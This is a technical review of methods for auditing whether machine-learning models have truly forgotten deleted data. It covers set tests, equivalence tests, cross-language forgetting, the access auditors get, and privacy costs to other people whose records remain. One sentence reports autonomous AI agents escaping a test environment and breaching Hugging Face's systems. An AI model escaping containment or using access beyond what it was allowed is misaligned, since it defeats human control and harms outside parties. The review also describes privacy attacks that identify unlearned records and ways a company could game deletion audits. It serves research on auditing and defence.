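| Real writer, 101 images | 8 | 0.534 | 0.539 | 0.14 |
| 16 mislabelled copies | 1 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.15 |
| 16 mislabelled copies | 8 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.91 |

With a single request, neither attack found a clear signal from the real writer, while the 16 copies gave a weak but measurable one. Benarroch and colleagues attribute this difference to the gradients. A mislabelled image shifts the parameters almost as much as the proof allows for, and identical copies all shift them in the same direction, whereas a real writer's images shift them much less.

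But the method adds noise in proportion to the size of the deletion request, so the real writer's 101 images were hidden by about six times as much noise as the 16 copies. Splitting the deletion into eight requests cut the noise to roughly an eighth, the amount meant for about 13 images. The real writer's separation then rose to 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.22), close to the 0.15 for the 16 copies with noise meant for 16. This means the ordinary images had left a trace that the larger noise masked, and each mislabelled copy left a trace perhaps as strong as that of six to eight ordinary images.

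For the copies, splitting raised the separation to about three times the certified limit. The proof assumes that requests are independent, but eight requests from one person are not. The separation grew about sixfold, well above the factor of 2.8 that √8 would give. There were 16 copies throughout and only the noise changed, so this result doesn't measure how evidence grows with group size.

A developer can stop the evidence from growing by adding more noise for larger groups, but this makes the model less accurate. Without privacy protection, the digit classifier was right 88.4% of the time. Training with enough noise to hide any one writer (up to 134 images) lowered its accuracy to 76.6%. Hiding groups of writers who leave together (up to about 390 images) lowered it to about 58%.

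### Which sets should be easiest to detect

The easiest forget sets to test should be those whose records resemble each other but little else in the training data. A clinic's reports, all written on its own template, would be a good example, especially in a small fine-tuning set where they make up a large share of the records. The Enron emails, the easiest of the three collections for user inference, are some early evidence for this.

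Resemblance to the retain set, by contrast, makes a group harder to detect. If a news agency asks a developer to delete its articles but other sites have reprinted them, a model retrained without the agency's copies will still predict their text well, so the deletion will change little. An author's ordinary prose may also be hard to detect in a huge pretraining collection, because the passages share a style and a level of difficulty but make up too little of the data for the model to learn much about either from them.

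A batch of requests from unrelated people should come closest to the √k rule, because their records share little noise and have little influence on each other.

No experiment described so far has varied the size of the set and the similarity of its records while holding everything else fixed. One that did could use a fine-tuned language model and forget sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 records, at three levels of similarity:

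- records from unrelated sources;
- different records from a single source;
- paraphrases of a few originals.

The researchers would match the sets on how detectable a record is when added alone, and keep the total amount of training data constant, because a larger training set weakens each record's signal. They would then train 50 models with each whole set and 50 without it. This would take 1,500 fine-tuning runs, fewer than the 4,000 models that Hayes and colleagues trained on web text. The standard error of each set's separation would be about 0.2. Repeating the experiment with other sources would guard against having chosen an unusual author.

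Plotting the separation against the group size k on logarithmic scales would show which effect dominates. Independent evidence gives a straight line with a slope of one half. Shared noise flattens the line as k grows, and mutual influence makes it steeper. In further runs, the researchers could toss a coin for each record to decide whether to train on it. This would isolate the record's effect on its own score, so they could separately estimate how records affect each other's scores. They should also score every set twice, once against unseen records from the same source and once against the models trained without the set, because the first comparison may cancel both shared noise and mutual influence.

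A first version would take little computing power. Benarroch and colleagues ran their whole membership experiment on a laptop in less than a minute, but they used a digit classifier, which may be a poor guide to a language model. The result would matter most to people with large archives. If evidence from a single author's records levels off at around 250 records, someone with ten novels in the training data has hardly any better chance of detecting them than someone with one.

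## What does passing a set audit show?

A company passes an ordinary set test when the forget set's average score stays below a threshold. That can happen because the model has forgotten the records, or because the test was too weak to detect that it still retains them. Either way, the auditor can only report finding no trace. Someone who asked for deletion wants to know that any remaining trace is smaller than some stated amount, which requires a different test.

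### Why a clean result can mean so little

In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) trained small models to rank S&P 500 companies by how much their share prices would swing over the next five days. Ye then retrained each model without one year of data, producing 3,200 pairs of original and retrained models. Every deletion was exact, so a sensitive audit should have detected the difference in every pair.

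Ye compared the average loss of ten original models on a deleted year with that of ten models retrained without it, and did this for 100 combinations of model design, training period and deleted year. The separation between the two groups ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 standard deviations. It was largest for 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, because the original models had memorised that year most strongly. For calmer years it was sometimes close to zero, because the retrained models predicted those years almost as well without having trained on them.

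In such a case, an auditor would get much the same result whether a company had retrained its model or done nothing. This matters little to someone worried only about the data's effect on the loss, because there was hardly any effect to remove. But a data owner whose licence has expired may want to know whether the company deleted the data at all, and the audit can't show that. Ye asks auditors to report the smallest effect they could have detected.

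### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that a substantial trace remains, so the company passes only if the test results rule that out.

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses a margin m, the largest average difference from non-members that still counts as forgotten.
2. The auditor measures the difference between the forget set's average score and the non-member average, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for it.
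3. The company passes only if the whole interval lies between −m and m.

The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the permitted range. If the true difference is as large as the margin, the company passes at most 5% of the time.

With k independent records and a known non-member average, the interval extends 1.645/√k standard deviations either side of the measured difference. If that is more than m, nobody can pass. To give a perfect deletion an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs

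k = ((1.645 + 1.282) / m)²

In the earlier example with an AUC of 0.52, training shifted each score by 0.071 standard deviations. Suppose the auditor sets the margin at half that shift.

| Records tested | Ordinary test: chance of passing if nothing was deleted | Equivalence test: chance of passing if nothing was deleted | Equivalence test: chance of passing after a perfect deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
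| 250 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 3% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 94% |

If a company ignored a request from an author with one novel (250 records), the ordinary test would still pass it 70% of the time. The equivalence test would pass no company, which is right when the evidence can't settle the question. The auditor should then call the result inconclusive, since failing an equivalence test does not show that a trace remains.

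Reaching the 80% target takes about 6,800 records here. Comparing each record's scores under the unlearned and retrained models would cut that to about 680 if the two scores correlate at 0.95, as in the earlier example.

Ignoring correlation between records leads to false accusations in an ordinary test, but in an equivalence test it makes the confidence interval too narrow, so companies pass too easily. Ye found that treating overlapping stretches of market data as independent inflated the test statistic by a median factor of 1.9, which would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

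### What to compare with, and how closely

Equivalence tests seem to be rare in unlearning research. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used them in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* to test whether it matters which parameters an unlearning method changes. On CIFAR-10, three ways of choosing the parameters left a forgotten class equally recoverable from the model's internal features, within the equivalence margin. But recovery was about 52 percentage points higher than for a retrained model, so none of the three came close to a correct deletion.

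A margin of zero would be too strict even with the right comparison. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) used unlearning methods to remove ten random images from a CIFAR-10 classifier, then tested whether the resulting models differed from retrained ones. With a margin of zero, three of their four tests rejected every unlearning method every time. These three tests also rejected models retrained without the ten images but with a different batch size or half as many training steps.

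Allowing a small tolerance (an ε of 0.1) did not fix this. The test still always rejected the models with half as many steps, but never rejected a simple method that trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images. The test was detecting differences in training procedure as well as any remaining influence of those images.

Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This test never rejected a properly retrained model, and it rejected three of the four approximate methods every time. But a model only has to be slightly closer to the retrained model to pass, so a large part of the difference between the original and retrained models can remain. Unlearning also counts as successful unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes passing easier.

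Some tolerance may be unavoidable for approximate methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines success as predictions within a distance ε of the retrained model's, and argues that methods using only gradients from the forget set cannot achieve this in general. The result of unlearning depends on the path that training took, which these methods ignore.

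A mathematical guarantee can limit the power of every test, while an equivalence test limits only the average of the score that the auditor chose. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) interprets certified unlearning as such a guarantee. In the simplest case, a test with a false-positive rate of α has a power of at most e^ε·α against the unlearned model. With an ε of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, no test can have more than about 5.5% power.

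Under the auditing model in *Governing AI Forgetting*, a company complies only if it passes every inspection. With 20 independent inspections and a 5% false-positive rate in each, a company that had deleted everything would still fail at least one 64% of the time.

### When some of the records remain

An auditor can learn little about individual records from a margin on the average. If the auditor allows half of the original shift to remain, a company could leave half of the records untouched and still be at the edge of the permitted range.

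Suppose a fraction p of the records keeps its full influence and the rest keep none. The average shift is then p·d, and because the number of records an auditor needs depends on the square of the shift,

k = ((z_α + z_β) / (p·d))²

Detecting that 10% of the data remains therefore takes about 100 times as many records as detecting that all of it remains. With a test whose AUC is 0.52, reaching 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate takes about 1,200 records if all the data remains and about 120,000 if a tenth does. With a strong test that flags 80% of members and 20% of non-members, it takes about three records if all the data remains and about 220 if a tenth does.

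#### Estimating the fraction

An auditor can estimate p instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, after finding that yes-or-no tests were erratic on partly used data. They trained image classifiers on varying shares of a 500-image dataset, along with other images. A simplified form of dataset inference and a test based on planted marks were both right when a classifier had been trained on all of the 500 images or none. In between, the verdicts fluctuated, and a test could be positive at 50% but negative at 60%. Each share involved a different model, and near the threshold, random variation between models can outweigh the effect of a few more images.

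Their correction starts from the share of records that a membership test flags. Some flags are correct and some are false alarms, so

guess rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

and solving for p gives

p = (guess rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the test flags 80% of members and 20% of non-members. If it flags 380 of 1,000 deleted records, the estimated share of members among the 1,000 is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 30%. The auditor measures the 80% and 20% rates on reference models trained on random halves of the dataset.

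With a single reference model, the average error at the worst value of p was below 0.1 in five of six image experiments and 0.18 in the sixth. With 42 reference models, it was below 0.1 in all six. To get a 95% confidence interval, the auditor applies the correction to each record's yes-or-no result, computes the standard deviation s of the corrected values, and takes

p ± 1.96 × s/√k

For 500 records, these intervals were about 0.1 wide on average and contained the true fraction more than 90% of the time.

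The interval depends heavily on the strength of the test. The estimate's standard error is approximately

√(g(1 − g)/k) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

where g is the guess rate. The table applies this to 1,000 records after a complete deletion.

| Test | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | ±0.04 |
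| Weak | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | ±0.77 |

If the weak test gave an estimate of zero, three quarters of the records could still remain. The weak test would need about 350,000 records to match the strong test's precision.

The formula also treats the two error rates as exact. If the auditor believes the weak test's false-positive rate is 0.47 when it is really 0.48, a perfect deletion will appear to have left 20% of the records behind. The same mistake with the strong test adds less than two percentage points. Testing more deleted records doesn't correct this error, though using more reference models can.

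Averaging the scores is somewhat more precise than counting flags. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the unused share by dividing the gap in average score between known members and the tested set by the gap between known members and known non-members. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, averaging lowers the weak test's standard error from 0.40 to about 0.32, which is still too large to be useful.

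#### What this means for deletion

The case p = 0 matters most to a deletion auditor and can be the hardest to estimate. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on varying shares of 50 new books. The estimate of p was off by 0.17 on average when they had used none of the text, compared with 0.03 when they had used 60%. An auditor with an error of 0.17 could not tell a complete deletion from one that missed a tenth of the records.

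A failed deletion is also unlikely to leave behind a random sample of records. When Tong and colleagues selected training images by how much they mattered to the model, the worst-case error rose from 0.06 to 0.11. Strongly memorised records are easier to detect and harder to remove, so a correction based on an average true-positive rate can overstate how many remain. Grouping records by how easy they are to detect and correcting each group separately reduces the problem.

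*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fraction of a set that was used in training, without training reference models. The method uses an image generator to make altered versions of the suspect pictures, which stand in for non-members. It also passes the suspect pictures through part of the same generator, so that both groups carry its traces. Testing 1,000 pictures on a large model took about 43 minutes, while training even one reference model would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

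On one autoregressive model, the average error of the researchers' best estimator fell from 0.14 with 100 pictures to 0.06 with 1,000, but did not improve with 2,000. On a diffusion model, it stayed at about 0.22 at every set size, which suggests bias. The researchers left out p = 0. Without the step that matches the generator's traces, the method overestimated small fractions. An auditor would need to confirm that this bias is gone before using the method to check a deletion.

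### Records that look too unfamiliar

A one-sided test that flags only unusually familiar records will also pass a set that unlearning has made less familiar than unseen data. Suppose unlearning has lowered the average score of 100 deleted records to 0.3 standard deviations below the non-member average. A one-sided test will almost never flag the set, while a two-sided test at the same 5% false-positive rate will flag it about 85% of the time. However, the two-sided test has less power to detect records that are still more familiar than unseen data. In the earlier example with 1,000 records, power falls from 73% to 61%.

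Even a two-sided test of the average score misses a set in which half the records score as too familiar and half as too unfamiliar. An auditor can catch this by averaging each score's squared difference from the non-member average. If half of 200 records score 0.5 standard deviations too high and the other half 0.5 too low, the average difference is zero, but a test of the squared differences has about 76% power.

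Researchers don't always treat excessive forgetting as a failure. *BLADE* (2026) reports positive privacy-leakage scores, which nominally mean too much forgetting, but interprets them as clean forgetting because the model still performs well on retained data. That performance shows that unlearning did not ruin the model, but the deleted records may still look different from unseen ones.

The forecasting experiment shows that a model can correctly delete a year of data and still predict that year almost as well. Ye measured the correlation between the models' ranking of companies and the true ranking. One group of models scored 0.55 on 2020 when trained on that year and 0.51 when trained without it, so nearly all of their skill on 2020 came from patterns in other years. An unlearning method designed to turn predictions for the deleted year into random noise made the models less like those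 retrained without that year, and its most aggressive settings lowered their score on later data from 0.49 to 0.42.

#### Finding what a model has unlearned

Unusual traces can reveal which records someone asked to delete. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests this risk with FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), which uses 258 unlearned versions of the language model Llama 2. In the main experiment, each model had unlearned a single question and answer, and the attacker had to pick that question out of five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

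| What the attacker used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Loss on the question | 20% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49% |
| Size of the gradient | 41% |
| Gradient in the added layers compared with the rest | 99% |

These figures come from about 100 of the 258 models. The researchers had unlearned each question by training a small set of added layers (a LoRA adapter). The most successful attack compared the gradient in the adapter with the gradient in the rest of the model. This attack was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates.

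Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning creates a sharp local bump in the loss. The forgotten question's loss rises but may still be lower than that of a question that was always harder, so the loss alone doesn't identify it. Its gradient, however, is large because a small change to the parameters would change the loss a lot. When the researchers unlearned 20 questions on a topic instead of one, the attack's winning margin over the next candidate grew about twentyfold.

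The 99% result required access to the model's parameters, including the adapter, and came from models that had gone through 600 passes of unlearning on a single question. An outsider who could see only the model's answers and their probabilities did barely better than guessing. But access to the original model makes the task easier. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing models before and after a deletion exposed deleted records more than an ordinary membership test on the original model.

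*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) instead treats such differences as evidence that users should have. It proposes deliberately creating a gap between deleted and retained records after unlearning, which an auditor with internal access can measure, and hiding it from everyone else. But a company could create such a gap without removing much of the data's influence, so the gap shows that the company treated the listed records differently, not that the model has forgotten them.

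### Can a failed membership test ever establish forgetting?

Sun and colleagues argue that a membership test can't show that a model has forgotten a record. Unlearned records can differ from both members and non-members, because training fitted the model to them and unlearning then pushed it away. When the test labels such a record a "non-member", the record may be of a kind the test was never built to recognise. They call the resulting mistake illusory forgetting.

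Their formal argument does not fully support this conclusion. They derive an upper limit on the test's error, with an extra term for the mismatch between the records used to build the test and the unlearned ones. This term raises the limit, which allows for more errors but does not prove that they occur. The experiments provide better evidence, such as the images that a simple test classified as forgotten but U-LiRA did not.

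Supporters of retraining reply that an auditor who compares the unlearned model with retrained ones doesn't have to assume that unlearned records resemble ordinary non-members. If the difference on the forget set is reliably within a small margin in both directions, the auditor has shown that the unlearned model behaves much like the retrained ones on those records. U-LiRA's reference models also reduce the mismatch between unlearned records and ordinary non-members.

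This reply works only for the scores that the auditor measures. In the FUMA experiment, the loss identified the forgotten question no better than chance, while the gradients identified it nearly always. The result of an audit also depends on when unlearning stops. The random strings that Hayes and colleagues tested were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, when their losses overlapped heavily with those of unseen strings. A developer who knew which score the auditor would use could stop unlearning at that point and pass the audit.

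#### Forgotten in one language, not in another

The form in which the auditor presents the records also matters. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck experimented with translations of the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. They made Llama 3 unlearn the facts in one language, then calculated forget quality (TOFU's p-value) in several languages, counting anything above 0.1 as a pass.

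| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed the audit everywhere except in Hindi script, and after unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in Hindi script. An auditor who tested only in the language used for unlearning would have approved the model in both cases.

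Under this rule, as in an ordinary set test, a model passes when the test fails to find a difference. After unlearning in English, the model passes in English (p = 0.257) and fails in Hindi (p = 0.040). With 400 questions, these p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.07 and 0.10 between the two cumulative curves, so the results are closer than "pass" and "fail" suggest. The failures after unlearning in Hindi are much clearer, with a gap of about 0.19 in Italian.

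A low p-value also doesn't show whether the model remembers the facts or has become worse at answering. After unlearning in Hindi, the model's general performance in English fell from 0.62 to 0.43, so damage may explain part of the difference. Another experiment makes it more plausible that some knowledge remains. Removing a parameter component shared by the languages made the model forget across languages, while removing a language-specific component mainly affected that language.

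The cross-language results come from one unlearning method applied to invented facts, and Lizzo and Heck do not claim that failures of the same size would occur elsewhere. They recommend testing paraphrases, translations and other scripts, then deliberately trying to extract the information. Anyone claiming that a model has forgotten something should, they suggest, state which of these tests it has passed. For an author whose novels are also sold in translation, that would mean testing passages from each edition, even if the deletion request lists only the originals.

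## What does a set audit need, and what does it reveal about the remaining data?

An author may want an auditor to test every edition of a novel, but the auditor can only use what the company reveals. Wider access allows better tests but also creates a privacy risk, because the queries that check a deletion can show whose records are still in the model.

### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor can see or do | Who usually can | Tests this allows |
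|---|---|---|
| The model's answers or labels | Any user | Looking for marks that users planted before training; extracting long passages |
| Probabilities for texts the auditor supplies | Some users; regulators on request | Set tests based on the loss, such as dataset inference |
| The models before and after the deletion | The owner; regulators on request; to some extent, requesters | Comparing each record with itself |
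| Retraining without the forget set | The owner | Checking the comparison records; equivalence tests against retrained models; tests of single records |

For the second row, the auditor needs the loss on particular passages, so an interface that gives probabilities only for the model's own answers is not enough.

Requesters can get part of the third row themselves by saving their records' scores before they send the deletion request. They can then use the paired comparison described earlier, which needs far fewer records. But they can't run new queries on the old model later.

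Only the owner can easily retrain the model. An outsider running the ε audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues would need the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data, as well as enough computing power.

More data can sometimes make up for less access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the model, number of queries and network size. Queries and compute mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query. They didn't study deletion, but a set test also estimates an average, so extra records may often compensate for limited access if the company is honest. Collecting more answers is unlikely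 to help if the auditor doubts that they are real.

In practice, outside investigators may get very little access. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only external investigators were three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

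### Pooling requests

One person often has too few records for a useful test, so requesters could pool theirs. In the earlier example, a novelist with one novel has only a 30% chance of detecting that the company deleted nothing. Five such novelists together have a chance of about 81% if the company ignored all five requests. If it ignored only one, the pooled test would detect this about 13% of the time, compared with 30% if that novelist tested alone. Pooling therefore suits people who suspect that a company ignores every request.

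The participants would have to use the same score, test the same version of the model and find comparison records suited to their own data. They wouldn't have to hand over the records they want erased. For a test of the average, each participant could share just the number of records, the average difference in score from the comparison records and how much the scores vary.

Users who planted marks in advance would also have to query the model anonymously, as Sommer and colleagues assume, so that the company can't tell who is checking.

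### Why checking a deletion can expose other people's records

In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) consider an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the rest of the training data. The auditor plays two games with the same queries and answers.

- In the compliance game, the owner has carried out either the full deletion or only part of it, and the auditor has to say which.
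- In the curiosity game, the auditor has to say whether a particular record is in the retain set.

In partial deletion, an η-honest owner moves the model's parameters a fraction η (eta) of the distance that full unlearning would move them. The owner does nothing at η = 0 and completes the deletion at η = 1.

Winning either game means detecting a small shift in the parameters. Let g be the retained record's gradient, G the sum of the forget set's gradients, H the curvature of the total loss and n the number of training records. Ignoring signs and small errors,

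shift that the owner left undone = (1 − η)·H⁻¹G / n

shift that the retained record causes = H⁻¹g / n

A query detects a shift only if moving the parameters in that direction changes the model's answer. When g and G point the same way, any query that detects one shift also responds to the other. The alignment ρ (rho) is the cosine of the angle between g and G, adjusted for curvature. It is 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line, and 0 when they are perpendicular.

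The theorem turns this into a lower bound on β, the auditor's advantage in the curiosity game. The advantage is how much more often the best test outputs "member" when the record is in the retain set than when it isn't.

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (compliance audit's power − its false-positive rate) − error terms

κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) × (length of g / length of G)

Suppose κ is 0.2 and the compliance audit has 95% power at a 5% false-positive rate. If we ignore the error terms, β is at least 0.18. If the record was equally likely to be in or out, the auditor could guess correctly at least 59% of the time.

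κ rises as the owner does more of the deletion, because a smaller shortfall takes more sensitive queries to detect. For one record in the experiments, κ was 2.96 when the owner had done 90% of the work. Above 1, the leading term of the bound makes the audit at least as informative about that person's record as about the deletion.

#### Conditions

The proof requires a convex loss, as in logistic regression, and an unlearning method that updates the parameters in one step. The auditor sees only output probabilities with random noise, and chooses queries without knowing the retained record in question. An auditor who knew every retained record could avoid queries whose answers depend on them, but the company would first have to reveal the retain set. If the company allowed only safe queries, its restrictions would reveal the same information.

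Tang and colleagues emphasise the case where the training set grows while the number of queries and the noise stay fixed, because the error terms then vanish. But the leading term vanishes too, because one record's effect on any answer shrinks as 1/n. The audit loses its power if the forget set stays small, and κ falls to zero if the forget set grows with the training set. The limit therefore doesn't rule out an accurate and private audit of a very large deletion. For realistic sizes, the bound's strength depends on unspecified constants in the theorem, so the experiments matter more than the limit does.

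#### Who is exposed

The first experiments used logistic regression on artificial data with four classes. Most retained records had an alignment near zero, so the audit revealed little about them, but a few had a high κ. When the forget set was no more than a tenth of the training data, the most exposed record had a κ of at least about 0.2. Adding noise to the answers made both games harder, but the auditor could undo this by sending more queries.

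κ fell roughly in proportion to 1/√k as the forget set grew to k records, though more slowly for the most exposed records. This fits the earlier picture of gradients as arrows, where k perpendicular arrows add up to one that is √k times as long. Auditing a batch of requests should therefore expose a typical bystander less than auditing one small request just as accurately.

The proof relies on a single best solution and stable curvature, which neural networks don't have. Tang and colleagues tested networks trained on shopping records and CIFAR-10 images, and simulated partial deletion by running only some of the unlearning passes. The auditor got better at both games as the number of queries rose from one to 30. Exposure was greater when the forget set came from a single class, because retained images of that class resembled it. By the same reasoning, if a clinic deleted some of its patients'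 reports, an audit would probably reveal most about the patients whose remaining reports resembled the deleted ones.

These experiments show a tendency in neural networks that may not hold in every case. They tracked a fixed target record in each setting, so they don't show how many people would be at risk. The extra risk from an audit also depends on what others can see. If the public can already get the same probabilities, an outsider can make the same queries as an auditor.

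### When both models are visible

Access to the models from before and after a deletion makes it easier to identify the records that remain in the training data. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, removed 5% of the training data from image classifiers by full retraining, then tried to distinguish 500 retained images from 500 unseen ones. On CIFAR-10, they were right 91–94% of the time using both models and 82–86% using one. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the figures were 82% and about 70%. Retraining barely changed the models' confidence on retained images but changed it more on unseen ones.

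Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect. An ordinary membership test correctly identified about 80% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before a deletion and just over 90% after full retraining. A test using both models identified 96%. These percentages count only members, so they would also rise if a test labelled more images as members regardless of whether they were. The results from Xue and colleagues are stronger evidence because their measure also counts errors on unseen images.

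The effect depends heavily on how much the model has memorised. The classifiers that Xue and colleagues retrained got every retained image right but only 67–92% of unseen ones. Fu and colleagues compared models directly, using a test that sorts images into deleted, retained and unseen. It scored 53% on CIFAR-10 models that had overfitted badly and 38% on models that had barely overfitted, compared with about 33% for guessing. The risk also applies to text. The same kind of test scored 74% on a 70-million-parameter language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on short texts and then retrained.

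Fu and colleagues also found that larger deletions made their test more accurate. This is consistent with the fall in κ, because κ measures exposure relative to how well the audit detects an incomplete deletion, and a larger forget set makes the deletion easier to check. An auditor could therefore use fewer queries for a large batch.

Hiding the probabilities gives only weak protection. When Fu and colleagues returned only labels, the three-way score on one CIFAR-10 model fell from 63% to 53%. Differential privacy brought the score close to random guessing, but the model's accuracy on new images dropped from 68% to about 50%. A regulator could instead keep both models itself and release only the verdict. Requesters would learn much less about one another, although the regulator's own staff could still try to learn about them.

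### Evidence from the training process

A dishonest company may be able to pass behavioural checks without deleting anything, so auditors can also ask how it produced the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists evidence they might request, including earlier saved versions of the model, summaries of the training data, records of training runs and logs of computing use. For example, if a company says it retrained its model after a deletion request, the logs should show a run of about the right size.

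Cryptography can make such records harder to dispute. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a protocol in which the company publishes a commitment for each round of updates, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. The company then proves that it updated the model correctly since the previous commitment. Each requester also checks a proof that their record is absent. A trusted auditor can check the updates for all users, so that they don't each have to repeat that work.

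Such a proof covers only what the company committed to, so it can't rule out another copy of the data or another model trained on it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its inputs, to approximate unlearning. Proving that a company ran an approximate method doesn't show that the method works. An auditor could test that separately, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues do, using data that contains nobody's private records.

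The company could also supply behavioural evidence itself. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, build on the earlier idea of deliberately creating a gap between deleted and retained records. The company measures how far each record's average log-probability per token has fallen since the original model. If unlearning leaves too small a gap, extra training pushes the fall on deleted records towards 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. Retraining might not produce a fall like that. The system also drafts its answers with the original model and rejects drafts that the audit would flag, so it works more like an output filter than a deletion.

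Tang and colleagues doubt that any one safeguard is enough, and favour combining cryptographic proof with differential privacy in both training and unlearning. They warn that auditors who receive gradients or parameters may be able to reconstruct training records.

### Inspections and fines

Better evidence changes a company's behaviour only if someone checks it. *Governing AI Forgetting* treats deletion audits as a game. The company chooses ε, where a larger value means a less thorough deletion and a more accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, and weighs their cost against compliance and income from fines. The chance of catching the company is

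1 − e^(−mε)

In this model, any inspection at all stops the company from ignoring requests outright, because the auditor would certainly catch it. Further inspections and higher fines help less and less, because each improvement in deletion reduces accuracy more than the last.

When fines are high and there are many deletion requests, the auditor may do best to inspect less as requests increase. Deleting more data hurts accuracy more, so the company deletes less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. For example, if a fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection and the company chooses an ε of 0.14, the auditor's best response is an average of 7.4 inspections, which catch the company 64% of the time. If the company deletes less thoroughly and ε rises to 0.5, 4.6 inspections catch it 90% of the time. The auditor saves money and collects more fines, but the people who asked for deletion are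 worse off.

Announcing the number of inspections in advance always gives the auditor a better overall result, because it influences the company's choice. But it doesn't always improve deletion, because an auditor that puts enough weight on fines and costs will commit to fewer inspections, and the company will then delete less thoroughly.

The game assumes that inspections are independent and that each uses the best possible test. Repeated tests of one model share many of their errors, so each extra inspection would reveal less in practice than the game assumes. The game also assumes that every detection leads to a fine, but only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to one, according to figures cited in *Governing AI Forgetting*.

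In the game, the auditor doesn't account for harm to people whose records remain. If extra inspections mean extra queries, they give a curious auditor more information about those people. A regulator that counted this harm would have reason to query less and rely more on training records.
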